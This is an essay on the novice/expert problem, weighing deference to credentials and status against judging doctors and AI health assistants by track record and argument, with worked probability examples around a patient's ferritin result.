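# Trusting experts and automated systems by status rather than by checking

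## Experts, machines and the signs people judge them by

People get most of what they know from other people, and in specialised fields they usually have no way to check it. Someone who cannot judge an answer can still look at who gave it, using signs such as a degree, the name of a hospital or the company behind the software. Philosophers use the term "novice/expert problem" for the question of how a person who does not know a field can tell whom to believe in it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman traces the problem back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The problem now extends to automated systems, meaning software that gives answers or decisions, from statistical formulas to chatbots, because people judge them by many of the same signs.

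Suppose a fifty-year-old woman's blood test shows high ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Her doctor attributes this to a recent infection and wants to repeat the test in three months. That evening she types the result into an AI health assistant, which runs on a language model (an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language). Its answer is that her figures fit an inherited disorder in which the body stores too much iron, and that she should ask for a genetic test now. Both answers sound sensible to her. She is a layperson in this field, meaning she lacks the knowledge to judge the answers, and she would still be one if she were a professor of chemistry.

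Her situation is fairly common. In June 2026, half of the American chatbot users surveyed by the Pew Research Center (2026) said they used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 39% said they used them to understand lab results.

She can see that the doctor has a licence, a post at a teaching hospital and a calm manner. The assistant has a famous company's name on it and a badge showing that a regulator has cleared the product, and its website lists a score above 90% on questions from the exam that doctors sit for their licence. Both gave her reasons, but she lacks the facts that would settle the matter: how much ferritin an infection normally adds, how often a value like hers turns out to be the inherited disorder, and how often this doctor or this assistant has been wrong about patients like her. The doctor may well not know his own error rate either.

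The licence, the hospital, the brand, the clearance and the exam score are all status signals: visible marks of standing that observers take as evidence of quality. The licence is also a credential, which is a status signal that an institution issues after some test or training. If she accepts the doctor's answer because he is a doctor, without judging his reasons, that is deference. (Some philosophers mean something stricter by the word. For Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later chapter that shares Goldman's main title, treating someone as an authority means going along with all their judgments in the field, whatever other reasons one has.)

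The alternative to deference is a direct check, which tests the answer itself by working through the reasons, repeating the result or comparing it with the known outcome. In her case, another blood test, measuring how much iron the blood's transport protein is carrying, would help to separate the two explanations. But she would have to know to ask for it, and somebody else would have to interpret it. Without a direct check, she might want a track record, the known share of a source's past answers that turned out right. A doctor has a track record only if somebody has counted how many of their past diagnoses were right.

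These terms rest on a distinction between being an expert and passing for one. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about the field, well beyond what most people have, and the skill to apply it to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, correctly or not. Grundmann points out that a person can have expertise without the reputation, like an unrecognised genius, or the reverse, like a charlatan. Status signals show reputation directly, but how far they also show expertise is an open question.

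### Five kinds of evidence open to a layperson

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson necessarily relies on an expert blindly, because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson can lack the expert's reasons and still have her own reasons for thinking that they are good. He lists five possible sources of such reasons when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who judge or certify experts, signs of interest or bias, and track record. Only the appraisals are status signals in the full sense, though a couple of the others are partly status signals.

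The first sign is how each side argues. Most of the statements in an expert's case are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot tell whether they are true. But she can see whether each side answers the other's points. If the doctor has an answer to each point the assistant raised, and the assistant has no answer to the doctor's, that is some sign that the doctor knows more, even though she cannot judge any single answer. Goldman adds that speed and smoothness might count a little, but partly withdraws this because a well-coached witness is smooth too. Grundmann doubts that this kind of evidence has any real weight, since a quack can argue as well as an expert or better.

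A language model's manner gives people even less evidence of its competence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI systems lack the signs that show when a person has reached the limits of their knowledge, such as hesitation and self-doubt. That is a bit strong for chatbots, which do hedge and can lay out their reasoning step by step. But Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that models tend to be overconfident, and that the reasoning they display can be a plausible story attached to an answer already fixed. A patient who has learned to interpret a doctor's pauses has no comparable sign to rely on with a chatbot.

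Agreement looks more promising: she could get a second opinion. Goldman shows with a little probability theory why this sometimes helps and sometimes does nothing. Let H be the hypothesis that she has the inherited disorder, X the event that one expert diagnoses it, and Y the event that another does too. The weight of both diagnoses together is the ratio

P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H) ÷ [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)].

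If a specialist diagnoses a disorder in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who do not, her diagnosis multiplies the odds that a patient has it by 4. If a second, equally accurate specialist examines the patient independently and makes the same diagnosis, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, for a total of 16. But if the second specialist only reads the first one's letter and agrees with it 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, her agreement is equally likely in either case, so the odds are still multiplied only by 4. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second opinion adds weight only to the extent that the person giving it might have caught the first one's mistake.

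If two chatbots give the same answer, their agreement could be little better evidence than one answer alone. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems trained on overlapping data for similar purposes may converge in their behaviour.

Goldman treats credentials such as degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as appraisals of an expert by other experts. A medical school certifies students who have mastered the methods it considers fundamental and who believe what it takes to be the basic facts. A doctor's licence is therefore evidence, roughly, that earlier doctors agreed with this one about the basics of medicine. That evidence is useful, but only as reliable as the certifiers. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions as a case where many practitioners had credentials but their expertise was doubtful. Grundmann worries instead that certificates and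 awards mostly reflect past expertise. His example is Peter Duesberg, a renowned virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. A licence also covers medicine as a whole, so it gives no specific evidence about a doctor's answer to a particular question, such as one about ferritin.

Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A reader would want to know who paid, though the difference doesn't prove that the company studies were wrong, since companies may choose to fund studies of their better drugs. The brand on the assistant the patient uses is a status signal, but it also identifies a company that gains if she keeps using the product,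 so it gives her a reason to trust the assistant less as well as more. A bias that runs through a whole profession is much harder for her to detect, because the people she would ask about it share it.

Goldman thinks track record is perhaps the best of the five sources. He argues that laypeople can eventually check some answers they could not judge when they were given, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain to everybody later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the street can see whether it happens on the day. Medicine sometimes works this way too, since a patient who cannot choose among tens of thousands of drugs can still tell whether she got better. If some experts who have proved themselves like this train others, it is reasonable to expect something similar of the trainees, so a credential can be a kind of second-hand track record.

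Checking track records has severe limits, though. Goldman says that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Grundmann adds that experts in many fields make few predictions, and that outsiders often cannot interpret the results when predictions do come true. The woman with high ferritin may know in three months which answer was correct, but that will be only one case, and it will come after the decision.

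Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, raises a more general objection to the list. He accepts that the criteria are the right ones and that people do use them, but argues that using them well takes the expertise the layperson lacks. To know whether a consensus is independent enough to count, for example, she would need to know how much the researchers in that field properly rely on one another, which differs between subfields. In Levy's view, people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have to new sources. Someone who trusts hospitals will trust a hospital's doctor, while someone who distrusts hospitals will be unimpressed by the doctor's licence. The objection seems right about agreement and argument, but it has less force against a simple count of past successes, where someone has made one.

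### How a person and a machine differ

Goldman wrote about people, and his list makes assumptions about them that do not hold for software. A doctor can lose his own licence, patients can sue him, and colleagues can stop sending him patients. Marchal and colleagues say the credibility of human experts rests on such arrangements, including peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. These arrangements give a patient a reason to trust a doctor without knowing his error rate, because the doctor has something to lose by being careless. The strength of that reason depends on whether anyone notices his errors.

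The assistant loses nothing when its advice goes wrong, and any legal claim is made against somebody else. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice had put him off getting treatment and nearly killed him. It also reports on a draft bill in Utah that would establish whether developers, doctors or healthcare organisations are responsible for such errors.

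*Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) adopts the view of the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans that a person becomes an expert through both individual accomplishment and recognition by others. Software does not go through that process, so it has to borrow its standing, which it can do in four main ways.

People first judge an automated system by its maker. A company's record of good products is sometimes decent evidence about a new one. Unlike a doctor's name, though, a product's name can stay the same while the company replaces the model behind it, so a good experience last year may have been with a different system.

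Regulators are another source of these signs. A clearance means that an official body has looked at the product, which a logo can't show, but it covers only a stated use. If the badge on the patient's assistant is for a feature that reads heart rhythms from a watch, it has no bearing on her blood test, and she would need to read the small print to find that out.

MedQA, a standard set of test questions for language models, comes from medical licensing exams written for people, so a high score makes a model sound qualified to practise medicine. But people who pass these exams also go through years of training and supervised work on wards, and the exam only has to sample the abilities they build that way. A model can get the same score without that training or experience. Marchal and colleagues therefore treat such tests as a baseline, and propose that experts also supervise evaluations of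 systems taking on expert roles, including checks against real outcomes and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

Finally, professionals can endorse a system by using it or recommending it. Patients care how professionals use AI. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that Americans are open to AI doing a range of medical tasks but largely want a human to review what it does. Kikuchi (2026) found in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% think it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is involved. How much an endorsement should count depends on how the professional came to give it. A doctor adds evidence if he has compared the system's answers with a few hundred of his own cases. One who adopted it because of its brand and clearance is again Goldman's non-discriminating reflector,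 and a patient who treats the brand, the clearance and the doctor as three separate points in its favour is counting the same evidence more than once.

According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people do not usually regard a calculator, a map or a clock as an authority in the way they regard an expert, but many now regard chatbots that way. The paper attributes this partly to the human-like impression that chatbots make.

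Whether a machine can deserve expert status is disputed. Lange thinks that some AI systems qualify as authorities because they are reliably better than their users in a given field, regardless of what goes on inside them. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high accuracy gives a system genuine expertise or obliges people to rely on it. For the woman with the blood test, how often each source is wrong about cases like hers matters more than whether it is called an expert.

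Machines have one advantage here, because researchers can test them in bulk. They can give the same photographs to ten different apps and count the errors, but it would be hard to arrange that test with ten busy doctors. Tanatarova reports that researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten apps this way that analyse photos for skin cancer, and found that none met the benchmarks for accurately identifying concerning lesions, which someone choosing an app by its name or appearance could not have known.

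One view is that she should defer to credentials, because the institutions that issue them have done checking that she cannot do. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should judge experts by track record and argument, not status, and ask for evidence of both where it is missing. Her hospital faces a similar problem when it chooses an AI system for its doctors. A common policy in such purchases is to choose the best-known supplier, because buyers are unlikely to be blamed for that choice.

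## The case for deferring to credentials

The argument for deference starts from how little anyone can check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and a lot of it takes years of training to understand.

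Hardwig doesn't think this makes the beliefs irrational. In his formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Here B is the woman with high ferritin, A is her doctor, and p is the claim that an infection raised her ferritin. Her reasons are all about the doctor. Hardwig even denies that they are evidence for p, since he thinks the case for an infection gets no stronger when she learns that her doctor has looked into it. That seems doubtful, because by Goldman's arithmetic a diagnosis from someone who is usually right should change the odds she gives p. But the rest of the argument requires only the weaker claim that her reasons depend on her doctor's.

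She could try to escape this dependence by studying the subject, roughly as Kant advised in telling people to think for themselves. Hardwig calls that a romantic ideal. Someone with enough talent could stop relying on any particular expert, but a person who tried to do without all experts would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. Asking other doctors about her doctor doesn't free her either, because she then relies on them.

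Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper, with 99 authors, on short-lived "charmed" particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then analysed the data, and one group spent some 60 person-years doing about a third of the analysis. They found 47 charm events and based the result on the 37 that passed every check. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from, and none of them could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might call for. They could not have produced the result without trusting one another. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

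Hardwig's definition of an expert links his argument to credentials. He requires long and systematic inquiry but not true views, because outsiders can often find out who has done the work when they can't tell who is right. A degree or a licence is a record of some of that work. Hardwig adds that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than the layperson's own, so a patient can benefit from deferring without finding the best doctor in the city. This holds only in fields where inquiry works, as he more or less says himself, so it wouldn't apply to someone who had studied astrology for thirty years.

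Hardwig accepts that a layperson can reasonably decline to defer if she suspects that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more for her than for another expert, who can ignore the motive and examine the argument. She can also raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can judge whether they are any good. If the experts disagree, she should suspend judgment or admit that her choice is not based on reason.

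Hardwig repeated in 1991 that this kind of trust is at least partly blind. Goldman gives the counterexample of a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the speaker, but he loses it if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Facts about a speaker can therefore make trust more or less reasonable, so a patient who checks that her doctor has a licence isn't trusting blindly, though her evidence may be limited.

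### Replacing one's own reasons

Deferring to an expert can mean giving the expert's opinion a lot of weight or giving one's own opinion none. Linda Zagzebski defends the stricter version in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarizes her argument, which begins with self-trust. Nobody can show that their own memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so everyone has to start by trusting them. Other people have the same sort of faculties, so consistency requires some trust in theirs too. Some people are also better placed to find the truth in a particular field. If a patient judges, as carefully as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what her doctor believes than by working it out herself, she should treat him as an authority.

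According to the pre-emption thesis, when a layperson treats an expert as an authority, his belief gives her a reason that replaces her other reasons on the question and "is not simply added to them". She doesn't have to forget those other reasons. Zagzebski compares her to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He still knows that he is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but neither fact is part of his reason for stopping.

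Her main support for this is an argument by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. To illustrate it, suppose that a doctor and a patient each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, that the doctor gets 90 right and the patient 60, and that their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both will be right on 54 questions and both wrong on 4, while the doctor alone will be right on 36 and the patient alone on 6. If the patient always follows the doctor, she scores 90. If she instead sides with herself in a third of their 42 disagreements, chosen at random, she loses 12 of his correct answers and gains 2 of her own, so giving some weight to her own judgment lowers her score to 80.

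Zagzebski also cites experiments in which subjects predict the next flash of a light that is green 75% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about three-quarters of the trials, which works out to being right only 62.5% of the time. She concludes that one should always follow an expert's advice, not just usually.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, gives two good replies to Raz's argument. The first is that the argument supports doing what the authority recommends, but not setting aside one's own reasons when deciding. A patient who weighs everything, but gives the doctor's view so much weight that it always wins, will also score 90. The second is that following the authority except when one knows he is wrong would do better than always following him. In the example above, a patient who could pick out her 6 good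 disagreements would score 96.

But she may not be able to tell which cases she is right about. Overruling the doctor helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it, and on these figures she is right in one disagreement out of seven. She would have to be much better at sensing when she is right than she is at medicine, and the bias that distorts her medical judgment may distort that sense too. Lackey herself gives the example of someone who is bad at recognising sexism but has a colleague who is good at it. If he weighs the colleague's opinion against his own beliefs, he is relying on the same beliefs that misled him.

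The argument also requires the expert to be clearly more reliable than the person deferring. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) says that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

### When the authority is badly wrong

The best-known objection to pre-emption is that it leaves people unable to notice a gross error. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski replies that the patient trusts her own belief that this is too many pills more than her judgment that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor stops being an authority for her.

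Lackey objects that a patient who compares the doctor's advice with what she already knows about pills is weighing evidence, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out. If she had set aside everything she knew, it is hard to see why 4,000 pills would seem odd to her. Lackey also worries about people whose authorities are bad from the start. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may judge, as carefully as she can, that the group's leaders are her best guide, and pre-emption then requires her to stop counting the evidence against them.

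Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, tries to save the view by narrowing it. He says that an expert's judgment replaces only the layperson's reasons from within the expert's field, because the expert handles those better. The layperson can still use reasons from outside it, such as that other experts disagree, that the expert has contradicted himself, or that his claim conflicts with what another field has established.

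Grundmann also thinks that sounding absurd is little reason to reject a claim. Adding 12 metres to a rope lying tightly around the equator would leave a gap of about 1.9 metres between the rope and the ground all the way round, though most people expect almost no gap. A layperson who rejected whatever seemed obviously false to her would reject this too, along with much of modern physics.

This is a better answer than Zagzebski's, but it is incomplete. Jäger points out that in a thoroughly corrupt community there may be no dissenting experts and no contradictions to find. He also doubts that authorities have always considered the layperson's reasons. He gives the example of the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated a plan to fly at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no explanation and took off.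 Bocheński followed him, but may have had good reasons that the instructor had never heard.

Patients are often in that position. The woman with high ferritin might know that her uncle had the inherited iron disorder, and a doctor with ten minutes for the appointment might not have asked. Under strict pre-emption, she would have to disregard what she knows once he had given his opinion. Telling him would be far more sensible. Hardwig's version of deference lets her do that and leaves the doctor to decide how much the information matters.

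Lackey would go further and treat experts only as advisers, whose testimony is always one piece of evidence among others. Jurors already treat expert witnesses this way. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a competent colleague's passing remark. The diagnosis is correct, but she hasn't seen the test results and couldn't explain them, and Lackey argues that she was in no position to announce it.

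That seems right about how experts should behave, but it is less helpful for choosing between them. Lackey says a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains things more clearly or listens better. This is true, but a charming person with no real expertise may also do both very well.

### Good arguments for false conclusions

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Scott, 2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends deference from his own experience of being wrong. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they would accept a conclusion once they had seen a valid argument for it. Alexander thinks most people are wise not to have this skill. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrite ancient history, and found him convincing. Then he found the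 rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were about as persuasive as Velikovsky and whose theories couldn't all be true.

He concluded that in a field he didn't know, a skilled arguer could talk him into nearly anything, so being convinced by an argument meant very little. The ratio Goldman uses for second opinions gives the same result. If an argument would persuade a layperson just as easily whether its conclusion were true or false, the ratio is 1 and her odds should not change. Grundmann claims more generally, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, that unrestricted use of one's own critical thinking is a mistaken ideal, and that this ideal helps explain why so many people distrust experts.

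Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most matters, and he is glad that some people keep taking strange arguments seriously, because they are the ones who find out when something everyone believes is wrong. The advice to stick with what one believed before hearing an argument is good for someone who already trusted doctors, but it would also lead someone who trusted a homeopath to keep doing so.

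### Choosing whom to defer to

The case for deference depends on people starting with roughly the right authorities, or being able to find them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that ordinary citizens can find them for scientific questions. She proposed that citizens consider whether a person has expertise in the relevant field, is honest, and responds responsibly to evidence and criticism, and whether the experts agree. They would judge expertise mainly by credentials, ranking a publishing climate scientist above a scientist from another field, and both above somebody with no scientific training. Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review and repeating a claim after others have refuted it.

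Anderson's test case was climate change, where her criteria clearly favor one side. Levy doubts they would persuade anyone already on the other side. A layperson can look up the consensus and how often other researchers have cited a scientist, but dissenters say that the consensus is groupthink and that scientists cite their friends. Levy compares a layperson who tries to judge whether the dissenters are right to a scientist who makes confident pronouncements outside their own field. He advises giving up the search for a test that would work for everyone and improving the trust that people start with.

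Credentials let a patient rely on an institution's judgment of a doctor, but the patient still has to know which institutions to trust. A medical school vouches for the doctor and an accrediting body vouches for the school, yet a layperson is no better at judging accrediting bodies than at judging ferritin. Bogus institutes issue certificates too. Hardwig says that a chain like this has to end with someone who has the evidence. If it does, the doctor's belief is well founded, but the patient can't check whether it does.

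Laypeople can sometimes see whether things work. Most people couldn't explain why a bridge stays up, but they would notice if bridges kept falling down, and that gives them a reason to trust whoever licenses engineers. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "cognitive islands" for fields that offer no such test, where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. Ethics and the appreciation of art are the usual candidates. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath making a similar point, that there is no uncontroversial independent check of who is good at moral judgment.

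On a cognitive island, mistakes can compound. People with slightly bad judgment choose slightly bad teachers, who make their judgment worse, and they then use that worse judgment to choose their next teachers. No outside check interrupts this process. A certificate doesn't help, because the people who issue it may have gone through the same process.

The case for deferring to credentials is strong in fields where failures are visible and the people who issue the credentials suffer for them, and weak where only insiders can say what counts as a failure. Medicine includes both kinds of case. Anyone can see whether a broken arm has healed, but outsiders can't see whether a patient who recovered needed the treatment.

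### Whether software can be an authority

Hardwig says that a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the problem and then diagnose herself. When the woman with high ferritin typed her result into the assistant, she was reading up if the assistant is a sort of reference book, but getting a second opinion if it can be an authority.

Raz's argument applies unchanged to software because it relies only on the authority's error rate. Grundmann defines an expert as someone more reliable than the layperson at judging questions in a field by that field's methods, a definition that nearly fits software too. His examples of outrageous judgments include a calculator that displays 2 + 2 = 5, as well as the doctor with the 4,000 pills. Lange holds that some AI systems are authorities for roughly this reason.

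Andrea Ferrario and his co-authors argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems are not experts, however accurate they are, because an expert has to understand the subject and have intellectual abilities that these systems do not show. They think a person who has learned to use such a system well can form a kind of joint expert with it, and that other people should consider trusting that pair rather than the system alone. Jäger accepts that people speak of theories and instruments as having authority, but suggests that the authority of persons is more basic, because persons made the theories and instruments. That reasoning fits a thermometer, whose makers knew what it ought to show, better than it fits a model that gives a diagnosis none of its makers could have given.

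Arnon Keren, another defender of pre-emption, argues that telling someone something invites her to trust the speaker, and that accepting the invitation means lowering her guard. Another objection is that a program arguably can't issue such an invitation, since it has no belief to pass on and no intention of passing one on. Rico Hauswald, who has written on artificial epistemic authorities, discusses this objection and does not find it decisive. It probably isn't decisive for a patient who wants to know whether she has an iron disorder, but it matters more to whether anyone has wronged her if the answer is false.

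Lackey's requirement that experts be able to answer questions gives an odd result for machines. By this standard, a chatbot that answers follow-up questions is a better adviser than a program that only labels skin photographs and can't explain its labels, even if researchers have measured the program's error rate and nobody has measured the chatbot's.

Lange accepts that some systems are authorities but rejects pre-emption for them. He argues that the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger for these systems, because users can't see how a system reached its answer and may come to depend on it more the longer they use it. He thinks people should treat its output as one reason among others, which also keeps them in practice at making their own judgments. This suits a radiologist, who can compare the system's reading of a scan with her own. It works less well for a patient because, as Raz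 argued, mixing in her own judgment makes the answer worse if that judgment is poor.

Raz's argument is also harder to apply to a chatbot in practice, because it starts from a range of cases in which the authority is known to do better. A doctor's credentials roughly mark out such a range, and a cardiologist will usually say when a question is one for a kidney specialist. A chatbot will answer a question about ferritin or about a noise in the car in much the same tone. Somebody would have to test it on interpreting blood tests before the patient could treat it as an authority on them.

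She can't use pre-emption to choose between the doctor and the assistant when they disagree, since each answer is supposed to replace all her other reasons. Hardwig's approach is more useful here. She can take the assistant's suggestion to the doctor and ask why he thinks an infection is more likely than the inherited disorder, and whether the second iron test would settle it. If he has no answer, she can ask for a referral to a blood specialist.

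## The case for judging by track record and argument

In *We Trust The Statusful*, Robin Hanson argues that people mainly use status to choose doctors, lawyers, chief executives and fund managers, though they could use track records or incentive contracts. An incentive contract pays a professional based on results. For example, a lawyer might take a share of the winnings and get nothing if the client loses.

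Much of Hanson's evidence is about criminal justice. In polls he ran, people trusted prosecutors more than police, and judges more than prosecutors, prison wardens or parole boards. They also trusted executives who can overrule judges by issuing pardons. Some people say the higher officials have better incentives. Hanson replies that society chose those incentives and could give wardens the same ones as judges, so he finds status a simpler explanation. People may instead trust judges because judges hear both sides and usually give their reasons in public, though that wouldn't explain the trust in pardons.

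Hanson also suggests that clients don't ask for records because they gain some status from associating with a high-status professional, and this works best when the two seem to trust each other. Asking a famous surgeon how many of his patients have died would spoil that appearance of trust. If he is right, some patients would choose the famous surgeon even if they had good figures on every surgeon's results. In a later post, *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias*, he adds that people overrate their ability to read motives. They suspect people who bet on results or earn more for good ones of being greedy, but they don't suspect salaried professionals. Hanson thinks this causes enormous losses, but he doesn't try to estimate them.

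### Why people copy the prestigious

Hanson's explanation for the habit comes from cultural evolution, the study of how skills and customs spread as people copy one another. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out the theory in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), arguing that natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. These learners flattered and deferred to the people they copied so they could stay close and learn more. A newcomer could then find a good teacher with little effort by looking at who got the most deference.

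Judging people by prestige is useful when skill is hard to see. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) gives the example of hunting large, widely scattered animals, where a good hunter can come home with nothing through bad luck. Counting kills would be a slow way to find the best hunter. According to the theory, though, people should rely on prestige less once they can see directly who succeeds.

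People don't seem to reliably favor track record over status, even when they can see both. In one experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, participants designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons and could see how long other people had spent looking at each of four rival designs. In the third season, they could also see the designs' scores. They used viewing times and scores about equally, even though the two were unrelated. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that the first two seasons may have trained participants to follow viewing times.

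Arizona State University's *From leadership to influencers* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which 800 volunteers guessed which colour was most common in groups of coloured dots. Each then had to copy somebody else's answer, knowing how often the others had been right and how often people had already copied them. The volunteers considered accuracy, but they also favoured people who were already popular, sometimes giving popularity more weight. In many groups, one or two people were shaping most of the decisions within minutes. The researchers also ran simulations in which natural selection favoured this behaviour, so copying popular people may well be beneficial on average. But a twentieth person who looks only at what the first nineteen did before copying somebody is one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors and adds no evidence.

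The theory also implies that people will make certain mistakes. Some signs of prestige, such as confidence, are easy to fake. Others can persist after the skill behind them has become less useful. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters still get respect even though hunting matters less than it did and influence at village meetings now goes with schooling and fluent Spanish. Henrich and Gil-White also expected prestigious people to have influence outside their own field, because a learner who can't tell which of a hunter's habits make him successful may copy all of them, including his magic charm.

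The evidence for the theory is thinner than its popularity might suggest. Jiménez and Mesoudi found that most studies of whether prestige goes with skill had measured prestige or skill badly. Chellappoo (2021) argued that people pursuing their own goals could explain the results of two studies that researchers cite as evidence of prestige bias just as well. Hanson's argument could still hold if the evolutionary theory were false, because it depends on people relying on prestige when they have something better to go on. The arrowhead and dot experiments are some evidence that people do this, though no participant was choosing a doctor.

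### When the argument makes the speaker's standing irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, argues that a speaker's standing should stop mattering once the listener fully knows the argument. He says argument "screens off" authority, using a term from probability theory that he explains with a garden sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and never otherwise. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night shouldn't change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

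Yudkowsky thinks authority works in the same way. If a claim is true, there will tend to be good evidence and arguments for it, and these lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, but a listener who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign. In symbols,

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument).

This is a claim of conditional independence, meaning that once the listener knows the argument, the expert's belief gives no further information about the truth. It holds only if the argument the listener has heard includes everything that connects the truth to the expert's belief. If the expert also knows of failed attempts to repeat a result, or has learned from long experience which kinds of step tend to go wrong, the expert's opinion is still evidence. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says people should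 trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than him when both make the same statement about probability. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra mattered more than Jaynes's reputation.

A layperson rarely meets the condition. The doctor treating the woman with high ferritin might explain his view in two sentences, but it rests on his training and all the patients he has seen. She would also have to judge whether each step was sound, and Alexander's experience with Velikovsky shows how easily that goes wrong. Mathematics comes closest to the ideal, particularly when a computer has checked the proof.

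Most people instead have an expert's answer and a rough check of their own. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, which are equally likely at the start. An expert gets such questions right 80% of the time, a reader who works through the arguments gets them right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, the odds that the expert is right are

(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 8/3.

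The first bracket is the weight of the expert's answer. The second is the weight of the reader's disagreement, since the reader would disagree with a correct expert 40% of the time and with a mistaken one 60% of the time. Odds of 8 to 3 give the expert's answer a 73% chance of being right.

If the reader's own check is right 95% of the time, the odds become (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95), or 4 to 19, and her answer has an 83% chance of being right. She should now go with her own answer, but with less confidence than the 95% she would have had before hearing the expert. If she had the complete argument and could judge it perfectly, the disagreement wouldn't affect her confidence. On these assumptions, she should side with herself only when her checks are right more often than the expert is.

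The same calculation applies to a program. If the program is right 80% of the time on questions of this kind, the results are again 73% and 83%. If it is right 90% of the time, its answer has an 86% chance of being right when it disagrees with the reader who is right 60% of the time. The calculation doesn't use the doctor's licence or the program's brand, which are useful only as clues to accuracy when nobody has measured it.

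Real cases don't usually start with even odds. Suppose one in ten women with results like the patient's has the inherited iron disorder, and the doctor and the assistant are each right 80% of the time, whether or not a patient has it. If the assistant says she has the disorder and the doctor says she doesn't, the assistant's answer multiplies the odds by 4 and the doctor's divides them by 4, so her chance of having it is still one in ten. It would then help her most to know how common the disorder is among women like her, which she can't learn from anyone's credentials.

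### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists have been comparing the track records of experts and simple formulas for almost a century. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

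In a 1943 study, college counsellors tried to predict students' first-year grades. They interviewed each student and had personality scores, extra test results and an eight-page form about the student's life. An equation that used only school grades and one aptitude test predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better.

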